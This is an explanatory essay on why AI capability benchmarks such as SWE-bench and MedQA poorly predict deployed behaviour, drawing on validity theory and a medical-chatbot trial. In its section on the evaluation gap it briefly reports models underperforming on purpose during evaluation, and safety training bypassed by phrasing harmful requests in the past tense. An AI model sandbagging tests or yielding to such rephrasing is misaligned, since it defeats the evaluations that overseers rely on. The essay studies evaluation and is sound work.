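# What AI Capability Benchmarks Can Show About Deployed Systems When User, Context and Use Are Left Out

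## What a capability benchmark measures and what it leaves out

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a combination of test data and a metric that a research community has chosen as its shared way to compare models. MMLU, a widely used example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and its score is the percentage of correct answers.

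People usually read a benchmark score as evidence of *capability*, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do. For example, in 2023 Claude 2 could resolve 1.96% of a set of software problems when working from files that a search program had selected. *Deployed behaviour* is what a system does when people use it for their own purposes, and what results from it. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting while its user kept correcting it.

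Most benchmarks include no user and little of the setting in which a system is used. In a survey of evaluations published by December 2023, fewer than 6% took account of interaction between people and AI systems, and fewer than 10% considered wider context (cited in Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*).

### Inside a SWE-bench task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from real software projects, so any feature of working life that it lacks is almost certainly missing from a multiple-choice exam too. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep a project's code (its repository), report faults or request features (issues) and propose changes (pull requests). Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted,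 that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One issue in this benchmark comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A Sphinx extension fails to format the heading "Other Parameters" properly when a certain setting is on. The model receives the *issue text*, which points to the suspect source code, gives examples that reproduce the error and lists software versions. Issue texts in the benchmark average 195 words. The model also works from the *repository* as it stood before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. It must produce a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The programmers' own patches change about 33 lines on average, so much of the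 work is finding where to make the change.

The remaining part is the *hidden tests*, short programs that run the code and check the result without being shown to the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the announcement of a cleaned-up subset, describes two sets: tests that failed before the human repair and pass after it, and tests that passed both before and after, which check that the patch doesn't break something else. A task has about 121 tests on average, nine of which must go from failing to passing, and the task counts as unresolved if any test fails.

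Jimenez and colleagues ran SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs, on the Sphinx task. It edited the right function, but its code behaved as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that builds the documentation with the setting off. The test suite is the *grader* here. A grader is any rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as correct.

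The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs it through the task. In 2023 it was simple. A search program picked some files, and the model read them with the issue and wrote its patch in one step. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human repair had changed, its success rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Harnesses now vary much more. The SWE-bench leaderboard for the Verified subset includes systems ranging from simple agent loops to ones that make several attempts and review them, and a separate "Bash Only" comparison is for comparing the language models directly.

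*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or training. Claude 2's score fell from 4.8% to 2.2% when the researchers asked it to write out whole files instead of patches.

### The same repair in a working project

Suppose a programmer at a company that publishes its manuals with Sphinx notices the Sphinx fault while doing something else. She tells her coding agent, "The parameter headings look broken, please fix." Requests like hers are normal. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 718 opening requests from SWE-chat and found that 88% stated the problem with little or no other information. The share was 7% among tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

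A user can also reply to the agent. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) points out that benchmarks of this type assume a complete and correct specification and leave no room for conversation. It cites a study of real sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time. Those figures predate the September 2026 release of *SWE-chat*, which has more than three times as many sessions as the first release, so they may have changed. Some corrections supply missing information, so users provide part of the specification only after the agent has made a mistake.

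Her agent also runs in a different setup from the benchmark's harness. It may run inside her editor, with the company's standing instructions, whatever tools her employer permits and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The benchmark also leaves out her situation. A colleague is halfway through changing the same file, the manual is due on Friday, and the company has altered its copy of Sphinx for reasons that nobody wrote down.

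When the patch arrives, someone reviews it and may reject it even if it passes every test, because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Jimenez and colleagues often found model-written code less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code, and they do not regard tests alone as a guarantee of reliable work. This problem is separate from any faults in the tests. After the review, readers follow the manual and another programmer has to maintain the code, whereas in the benchmark nobody uses the patch after the last test has run.

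Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls the set-up of SWE-bench Verified realistic because models receive what a repository maintainer would see. That is fair when the job begins, but the benchmark leaves out what follows, when a maintainer can write to the person who reported the fault and has to deal with the consequences of the repair. Both are part of the *deployment context*, which comprises the user, the surrounding system, the situation and the purpose.

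### Why designers take the context out

Benchmarks leave out the user and context mainly so that systems can be compared. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces benchmarking back to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s and states the principle that, under constant test conditions, a difference in results must come from the systems themselves. If one model worked with a patient user and another with a curt one, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the users. The principle applies only to the extent that conditions are constant, and two SWE-bench entries with different harnesses differ in more than the model.

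Designers also want a test to be repeatable. Projects on GitHub change, and their owners can rewrite the record of past versions. Jimenez and colleagues therefore copied the repositories and built a software environment for each release, so that another team can run the same task later and check the result the same way. A user can't be kept unchanged like this, because she learns from the first attempt and will ask differently on the second.

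Eriksson and colleagues observe that developers run benchmarks regularly while building a model because benchmarks are comparatively cheap and quick. They can still be expensive. According to Weidinger and colleagues, a single run of HELM, a broad suite from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on A100 processors for the open ones. Using human participants would add wages for every item.

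Automatic scoring leaves out those wages, but it also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Designers need problems that are hard for models and easy to check, and Jimenez and colleagues chose programming because tests can check a solution without a judge. Tests are poorly suited to grading vague requests. King and Flanigan cite a review that found 39% of SWE-bench's issues too vague to determine what a successful solution would look like. Human annotators checked the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, among other things. This screening makes the grading fairer, but it also tends to remove requests that a competent programmer would have asked to clarify.

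### What rests on the scores

Benchmarks began as research tools, but people outside research now rely on them too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models. Weidinger and colleagues find that static benchmarks also appear in marketing materials and procurement guidelines, where they influence what organisations buy.

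Regulators also use benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models when technical evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", and Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to classifying these models. They also expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

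These readers want different things from a score. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while a firm that might adopt it wants to know whether it can automate a particular task, and that both use the term "capability evaluations".

Each of these decisions concerns something beyond the test items, so each depends on some form of validity. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark whose construct validity has declined because scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. A higher score may therefore show recall instead of skill at repairing code. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that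 leading models' pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. The company has audited that benchmark too.

*External validity* is how far a result holds for people, settings and tasks outside the test. When Kim and colleagues used a model to shorten and reword 381 SWE-bench tasks to resemble real requests, the average solve rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points. *Predictive validity* is how well scores predict a later outcome that matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together.

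### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". One reason they give is that some benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Another reason is that testers cannot foresee every use or phrasing. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training, for instance, by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

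A benchmark can also miss a change that matters to users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable counterparts. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. The first study is more telling because the models' behaviour got markedly worse while their scores hardly changed, whereas any score short of perfect leaves room for some bad answers.

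Benchmarks tend to overstate how useful a system is and may understate how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe an agent whose code worked but needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a project could use it. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluation, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

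The evidence in this report ends before December 2025, and its numbers come from models older than those now in use. A stronger model may well be better at guessing what a user has left unsaid, but a benchmark that states everything the model needs would not show whether it is.

A model that resolves 80% of the tasks in a benchmark like SWE-bench can write patches that pass the benchmark's tests under the harness used, and it probably does so more often than a model that resolves 40%. A buyer would like to conclude that the model will save her staff time, a developer that its code is fit to ship, and a regulator that it will do no serious harm if used carelessly. The question is which of these conclusions the score can support when the test leaves out user, context and use, and which need another kind of evidence.

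## From a score to a claim about deployment

A buyer who expects a model to save her staff time because it scored 80% is making an inference, and some notation helps show where it can fail. Let Y(m, u, c, g) be the chance that model m succeeds when user u makes a request in context c and grader g judges the result. The context includes the task, the software around the model and the situation in which the request comes up.

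The designers of a benchmark settle everything except the model. They choose a stand-in for the user, u₀, which is usually a written prompt, along with a list of tasks under set conditions and a grader, g₀. The score is the average over that list:

S(m) = average of Y(m, u₀, c, g₀) over the tasks c in the benchmark

In SWE-bench, u₀ is the issue text and g₀ is the set of hidden tests. Deployed performance is also an average, but it runs over the users and contexts that occur in practice:

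D(m) = sum over all u and c of p(u, c) × Y(m, u, c, g*)

Here p(u, c) is the share of requests that come from user u in context c, and g* is the standard that matters to the people concerned, such as whether a patch still works a month later. The buyer wants to know D but has only S. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the sampling error in S but not the bias that comes from testing under the wrong conditions.

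### When leaving out the context is harmless

Suppose that a change of user, context or grader adds or removes the same number of points for every model. Then Y(m, u, c, g) = a(m) + b(u, c, g), where a depends only on the model and b only on the circumstances. If two models serve the same mix of users, b has the same average for both and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

D(A) − D(B) = a(A) − a(B) = S(A) − S(B)

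If lay users lower every model's score by 30 points, scores of 90% and 80% become 60% and 50%. A buyer who picks the higher scorer still picks the better model, but she shouldn't expect it to match its benchmark score in her office.

A ranking can hold under a weaker condition. If model A does better than model B in every context under the standard that matters, A also does better on average over any mix of contexts, even if the size of its lead varies.

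In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo recounts how Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019 for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The new photographs were a new, harder sample of the same task, so the retest doesn't show that the order would hold for different users or a different standard. Koyejo also warns that rankings may not hold when some developers train their models for the test more than others do.

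### How the ranking can flip

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of requests written by experts and 40% of those written by lay people, while model B succeeds on 80% and 60%.

| | Expert requests | Lay requests | Mix with 70% lay users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 66% |

A benchmark with expert-style prompts puts A ten points ahead of B. If q is the share of lay users, A's deployed success rate is 90 − 50q percent and B's is 80 − 20q percent. Both models succeed about 73% of the time when q = 1/3, and B does better when lay users make up a larger share.

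The order flips because A loses 50 points when the users change and B loses only 20. For B to come out ahead, that 30-point difference, multiplied by the share of lay users, has to exceed A's original lead of 10 points. If A had led by 35 points with the same losses, no mix of users would have put B ahead, so a large benchmark lead is better evidence than a small one that a system will stay ahead in deployment.

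The buyer therefore needs to know how much worse each model performs with users like hers, and roughly how many such users she has. An average drop across models isn't enough, because the ranking depends on how much the drop differs between models. For example, the drop that Kim and colleagues found with realistically worded requests is an average over seven models.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

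People use scores to support at least five claims about a model. The easiest to establish is that the model can do a task *at least once*. A single success is enough, provided that the grader was right and the model hadn't seen the answer in training. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions an evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials and got the highest scores from outputs that the models rarely produced. Those models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to. Knowing that a model can succeed may be enough for a regulator concerned about a dangerous ability, but it is of little use to someone who wants reliable help with her work.

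A benchmark score is a success rate under the benchmark's own conditions. A claim about the success rate in deployment requires a representative sample of users and contexts, and a grader that applies the standard that people will use.

A claim about *rank* requires less. The evaluator has to test the models under the same conditions and have some reason to think that changing the conditions won't reverse their order. She can check this by testing them on a small sample of requests from the intended users.

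A claim about a *trend* depends on the gap between S and D staying about the same over time. If it does, a ten-point rise in the score means a ten-point rise in deployment, even if both scores overstate performance there. Leaked test questions can widen the gap because they raise S without raising D. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, which suggests that exposure to the originals had inflated their scores. Running old and new models on fresh tasks with the same harness gives better evidence of progress.

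The hardest claim to support is that a model *cannot* do something. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet users who make 100,000 attempts will see about 1,000 successes. Running more attempts reduces this problem but doesn't rule out that a better prompt or tool would have worked. Evaluators therefore need to try hard to draw out the capability as well as run many attempts, and their case is stronger if the model also fails at easier steps that the task requires.

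Koyejo compares a benchmark used to guide research to a compass, and one used to show that a system is ready to a certificate. If the first is misleading, a developer loses a training cycle, but if the second is wrong, the harm falls mostly on users who had no say in the test. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) in which practitioners of all kinds said they used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product development and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. Regulators depend more than companies on evidence gathered in advance because they often can't run a pilot before committing themselves.

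### Validity as an argument

People who design exams have long had to justify the decisions that others base on scores. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that they write out every inference and assumption between a test response and the intended use of the score. They can then judge whether this "interpretation/use argument" is coherent and complete, and whether its assumptions are plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences, which would apply to a buyer's use of SWE-bench as follows:

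- *Scoring* turns an observation into a score. Here it assumes that the hidden tests accept correct patches and reject faulty ones.
- *Generalisation* takes the score as a sign of how the model would perform on other tasks in the same test setting.
- *Extrapolation* goes from the test setting to the real world, which for this buyer means the requests that her programmers type.
- *Implications* connect performance to a decision. A model that resolves 60% of requests may be worth buying if her staff can spot a bad patch in a minute, but perhaps not if it takes them an hour.

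A larger benchmark supports the generalisation step. It doesn't support extrapolation, where most of the omitted context comes back in.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a related framework for AI. It follows the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. A score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

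Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim concerns a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, or a *construct*, an abstract ability such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about. If it did not, the evaluator must either show that the score predicts the criterion or argue by way of a construct. In every case, the evaluator also needs evidence of external validity and of content validity, which means that the test covers the relevant material. The framework also includes consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test. For instance, a firm that mistook exam performance for broad reasoning ability might replace staff with an unsuitable system.

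They apply the framework to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Considering only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, they find different gaps for different claims:

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Evidence that matters most | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers multiple-choice questions in these sciences accurately | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds for similar tests | A comparison with other multiple-choice science tests |
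| The model answers scientific questions in general accurately | The score predicts results on other assessments | Correlations with graduate exams and with later performance |
| The model has general reasoning ability | The score reflects reasoning and agrees with other measures of it | A way to separate reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorisation |

To claim that the model can diagnose patients, an evaluator would need still more evidence, linking scientific reasoning to medical reasoning and medical reasoning to accurate diagnosis. Such an argument relies on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how abilities relate to each other and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI research doesn't yet have one.

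Most claims about deployment concern criteria. Our buyer wants to know what share of her programmers' requests the model will resolve, and she doesn't need a theory of programming ability if scores reliably predict that share. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems predicted accuracy in university linear algebra, people could use them to predict it even if they disagreed about what mathematical reasoning is. The buyer can therefore rely on a direct prediction or on an argument about ability, and researchers have examined both.

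### How designers justify their benchmarks

An argument about ability requires benchmarks that measure abilities well. Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark designers argue that theirs do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

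For each article, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the authors' claims. In GSM8K, for instance, the designers set out to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, although almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. While 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the most important figure for deployment.

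The choice of tasks can also limit what a score predicts, and 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Because students take it without a calculator, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define what they are measuring, exclude unrelated skills from the score, choose representative tasks and disclose the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K by these standards and find it generally valid for school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical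 reasoning. Even a benchmark that met all eight recommendations might not predict how a deployed system behaves, because they don't require designers to measure outcomes in real use.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that buyers and regulators may rely on.

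### Whether scores predict other scores

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the others. Scores do tend to rise together, but this may only mean that larger models do better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines this using results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from Boolean logic to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for model size.

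Psychologists use latent factor models to infer abilities from test scores. In the equation B = LF + E, B contains the observed scores and F contains each model's level on a few hidden abilities. L describes how much each subtask depends on each ability, and E covers measurement error and effects specific to individual subtasks. When Kearns fitted this equation, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. That factor also correlated with the number of parameters in a model, which suggests that much of this apparent general ability reflected model size.

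Kearns then let size influence the hidden abilities and let scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increased. This version produced three substantial factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns links the third to tasks in which a model must track changes over several steps. But a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split, so the curve probably accounts for most of the difference.

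Kearns held out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of that subtask's scores and predicted the rest. The new model's mean squared error averaged 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. Its advantage over the existing method wasn't statistically significant. Combining several scores may therefore predict a new one better than size alone does, but the held-out subtasks were multiple-choice questions from the same collection, so predicting them was easier than predicting performance in deployment.

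*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four popular benchmarks of common sense predict performance on eight other tasks that should require it, such as recognising indirect requests or judging whether a physical sequence of events is plausible. The study covered 23 open-weight models from six families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. It also included corrected or reworded versions of the four benchmarks, as well as three control benchmarks on other subjects.

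The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and the other, TRIP, about physical plausibility. For these two, commonsense scores also improved predictions for model families that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. On some tasks that involve implied meaning, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse. When Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for size, family and the control benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant.

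Someone choosing a model from these rankings would often choose badly. Models moved six places on average between a commonsense benchmark and another task. The top-three lists for each had an average overlap of at most 0.25, which is the number of shared models divided by the number of different models across both lists. Two lists that share one model have an overlap of 0.2.

Improving the benchmarks' questions didn't improve their predictions. Most revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, in which models work out what an ambiguous word refers to. WinoWhat's correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Fixing a benchmark's flaws can make it a fairer test without making it more useful for choosing a model.

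The study included only 23 models, so it could easily have missed real relationships. Some of its eight tasks also had few items (one had 31). The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to set answers, so no model wrote a reply. Salaudeen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from studies in which changes to training methods that raised scores on several benchmarks also tended to improve performance on new, real-world tasks. Benchmarks may be better at showing which methods work than at identifying the best model for a particular job.

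### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Kearns, and Gevers and Daelemans, compared tests with other tests. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, compare a benchmark result with what happened when people used the models. They describe the gap as a sum of contributions from the assumptions behind the test:

D(m) − S(m) ≈ sum of Γₐ over all assumptions a

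Each Γₐ is the change in performance when researchers drop assumption a and test under conditions closer to real use.

Raman and colleagues divide these assumptions into two groups. *Task assumptions* concern whether the conversations in the test resemble those in deployment. Researchers can check them by comparing test prompts and responses with real ones, and can then build a more realistic benchmark. *Outcome assumptions* concern whether what the benchmark scores leads to the result that matters. To check these, researchers need data on what people did, or what happened to them, after the conversation.

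The worked example uses a medical trial in which the models alone identified 95% of conditions, while the people using them identified 34%. When Raman and colleagues replaced doctors' descriptions with single messages written by patients, the models' accuracy fell from 95% to 83%, and in conversations with several turns it fell to 64%. Task assumptions therefore account for 31 points of the 61-point gap, and Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to outcome assumptions. Even when a model names the right condition, a patient can ignore it or choose another.

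These shares are rough estimates. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include the effect of anything Raman and colleagues didn't measure. The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Starting with several-turn conversations could change the 12 and 19 points, and starting with the outcome assumptions could change the split between 31 and 30. Raman and colleagues present the method as a way to find the most important assumptions and warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

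Another study they discuss shows an outcome assumption failing in a different way. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) gave health workers a language model to help them decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers rated the notes they wrote with its help more favourably, so a benchmark based on their ratings would have shown an improvement, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

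Raman and colleagues suggest that designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" that records who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, how many turns a conversation has, who makes the final decision and which outcome counts. A hospital could compare each entry with its own situation. In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, they recommend testing the task assumptions with real conversations first, then testing the most important outcome assumptions with behavioural studies or randomised trials. This order makes sense because comparing conversations costs less than running a trial, and a trial may be unnecessary if the model fails with real queries.

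They also argue that no benchmark can simulate how people will act on a model's advice. Designers could perhaps build such behaviour into a test, but researchers would first have to measure it by observing real users, and repeat this if the users or the models changed.

Records from deployment also need an argument to support a claim about deployment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to file on disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate may reflect easy roads. Dividing events by distance helps, as Kusano and colleagues did when they compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers, but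 the comparison still depends on matching the roads, places and driving conditions.

The formula for D(m) uses the same mix of users for every model, but in real records each model has a different mix. If experts buy model A and lay people buy model B, the records will show a 90% success rate for A and 60% for B, even though A would succeed on only 40% of the requests that B receives.

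## Leaving out the user

A benchmark uses a prompt, u₀, in place of a user. Someone has already decided what the model needs to know and stated it clearly, and only the grader reads the answer. In deployment, the user decides what to tell the model and how to word it. For example, a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema may not mention his stiff neck to a chatbot because he blames the seat. He may write "a bad headache", which could also describe a hangover. When the chatbot replies, he can add a detail, ask again or object that it has misunderstood him. He then has to judge its advice and decide whether to go to hospital.

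What the user does can raise or lower the success rate. A user who omits a symptom makes the task harder than the benchmark's version. One who spots a mistake and asks again gives the model a second chance, which a single-turn test doesn't allow.

Doctors' questions largely determine which details patients give. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the gap that history-taking must close before a case is ready to assess. It cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. When a benchmark question includes a finished history, much of the diagnostic work has therefore been done before the model starts.

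### A trial with 1,298 people

The medical trial that Raman and colleagues used as their worked example tested what happens when members of the public take over this work. It was reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles. The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones and bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key.

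Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from each person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved. All three models date from 2024, and the trial ran from August to October that year.

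| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in each participant's answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They mentioned one in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations with participants, and participants listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. On average, the success rate fell by about 26 points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the participant's answer.

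It's tempting to conclude that participants adopted half of the correct suggestions, but the stages don't multiply so neatly, because people could also list a condition that the model had never mentioned. Let m be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition. Let k be how often participants list a relevant condition in those conversations, and j how often they do so in the others. The share of correct final answers is then:

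F = m × k + (1 − m) × j

If m is about 69%, F is 34.5% and j is zero, then k is 50%. If j is 20%, meaning that participants came up with a relevant condition by themselves in 20% of the other conversations, k falls to about 41%.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

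The order of the models also changed between stages. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed relevant conditions most often. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and Command R+ overlap at both later stages, so the trial doesn't establish a new ranking, but a buyer has little reason to rely on the ranking of the models alone.

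The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users were correct a third of the time, that corresponds to about 47% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone, and people in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even so, GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleadingly positive.

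The scoring rule may exaggerate the fall from 94.9%. A list counted as correct if it contained at least one match, which favours long lists, and participants' lists were short. The rule affects the comparison with the control group less, because people in all groups followed the same instructions.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

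The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the patient's problem. One model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Their messages differed in substance as well as wording, though KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) presents the difference in advice as a matter of word choice, since the user told to seek emergency care had written "the worst headache I've ever had". Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts that only one of the two participants mentioned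 that the headache had come on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked the other about.

Thirty conversations out of 1,800 are too few to show how common each problem was. In some of them, though, the model made errors after the user had given a reasonable description, so better instructions for users would prevent only some of the errors.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. Some scenarios had few matching questions (tinnitus had six), and noisy scores weaken a correlation,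 but noise is a poor explanation for repeated gaps of 60 points.

### Newer models and trained users

One objection is that the models are old. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI, citing internal data, said that its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which it has retired. Exam results have also risen. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions.

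The 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could close only a small part of the gap. A newer model would help more if it asked for missing symptoms and made its main conclusion hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with users. A general practitioner who was one of the trial's researchers writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026) reports that the team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

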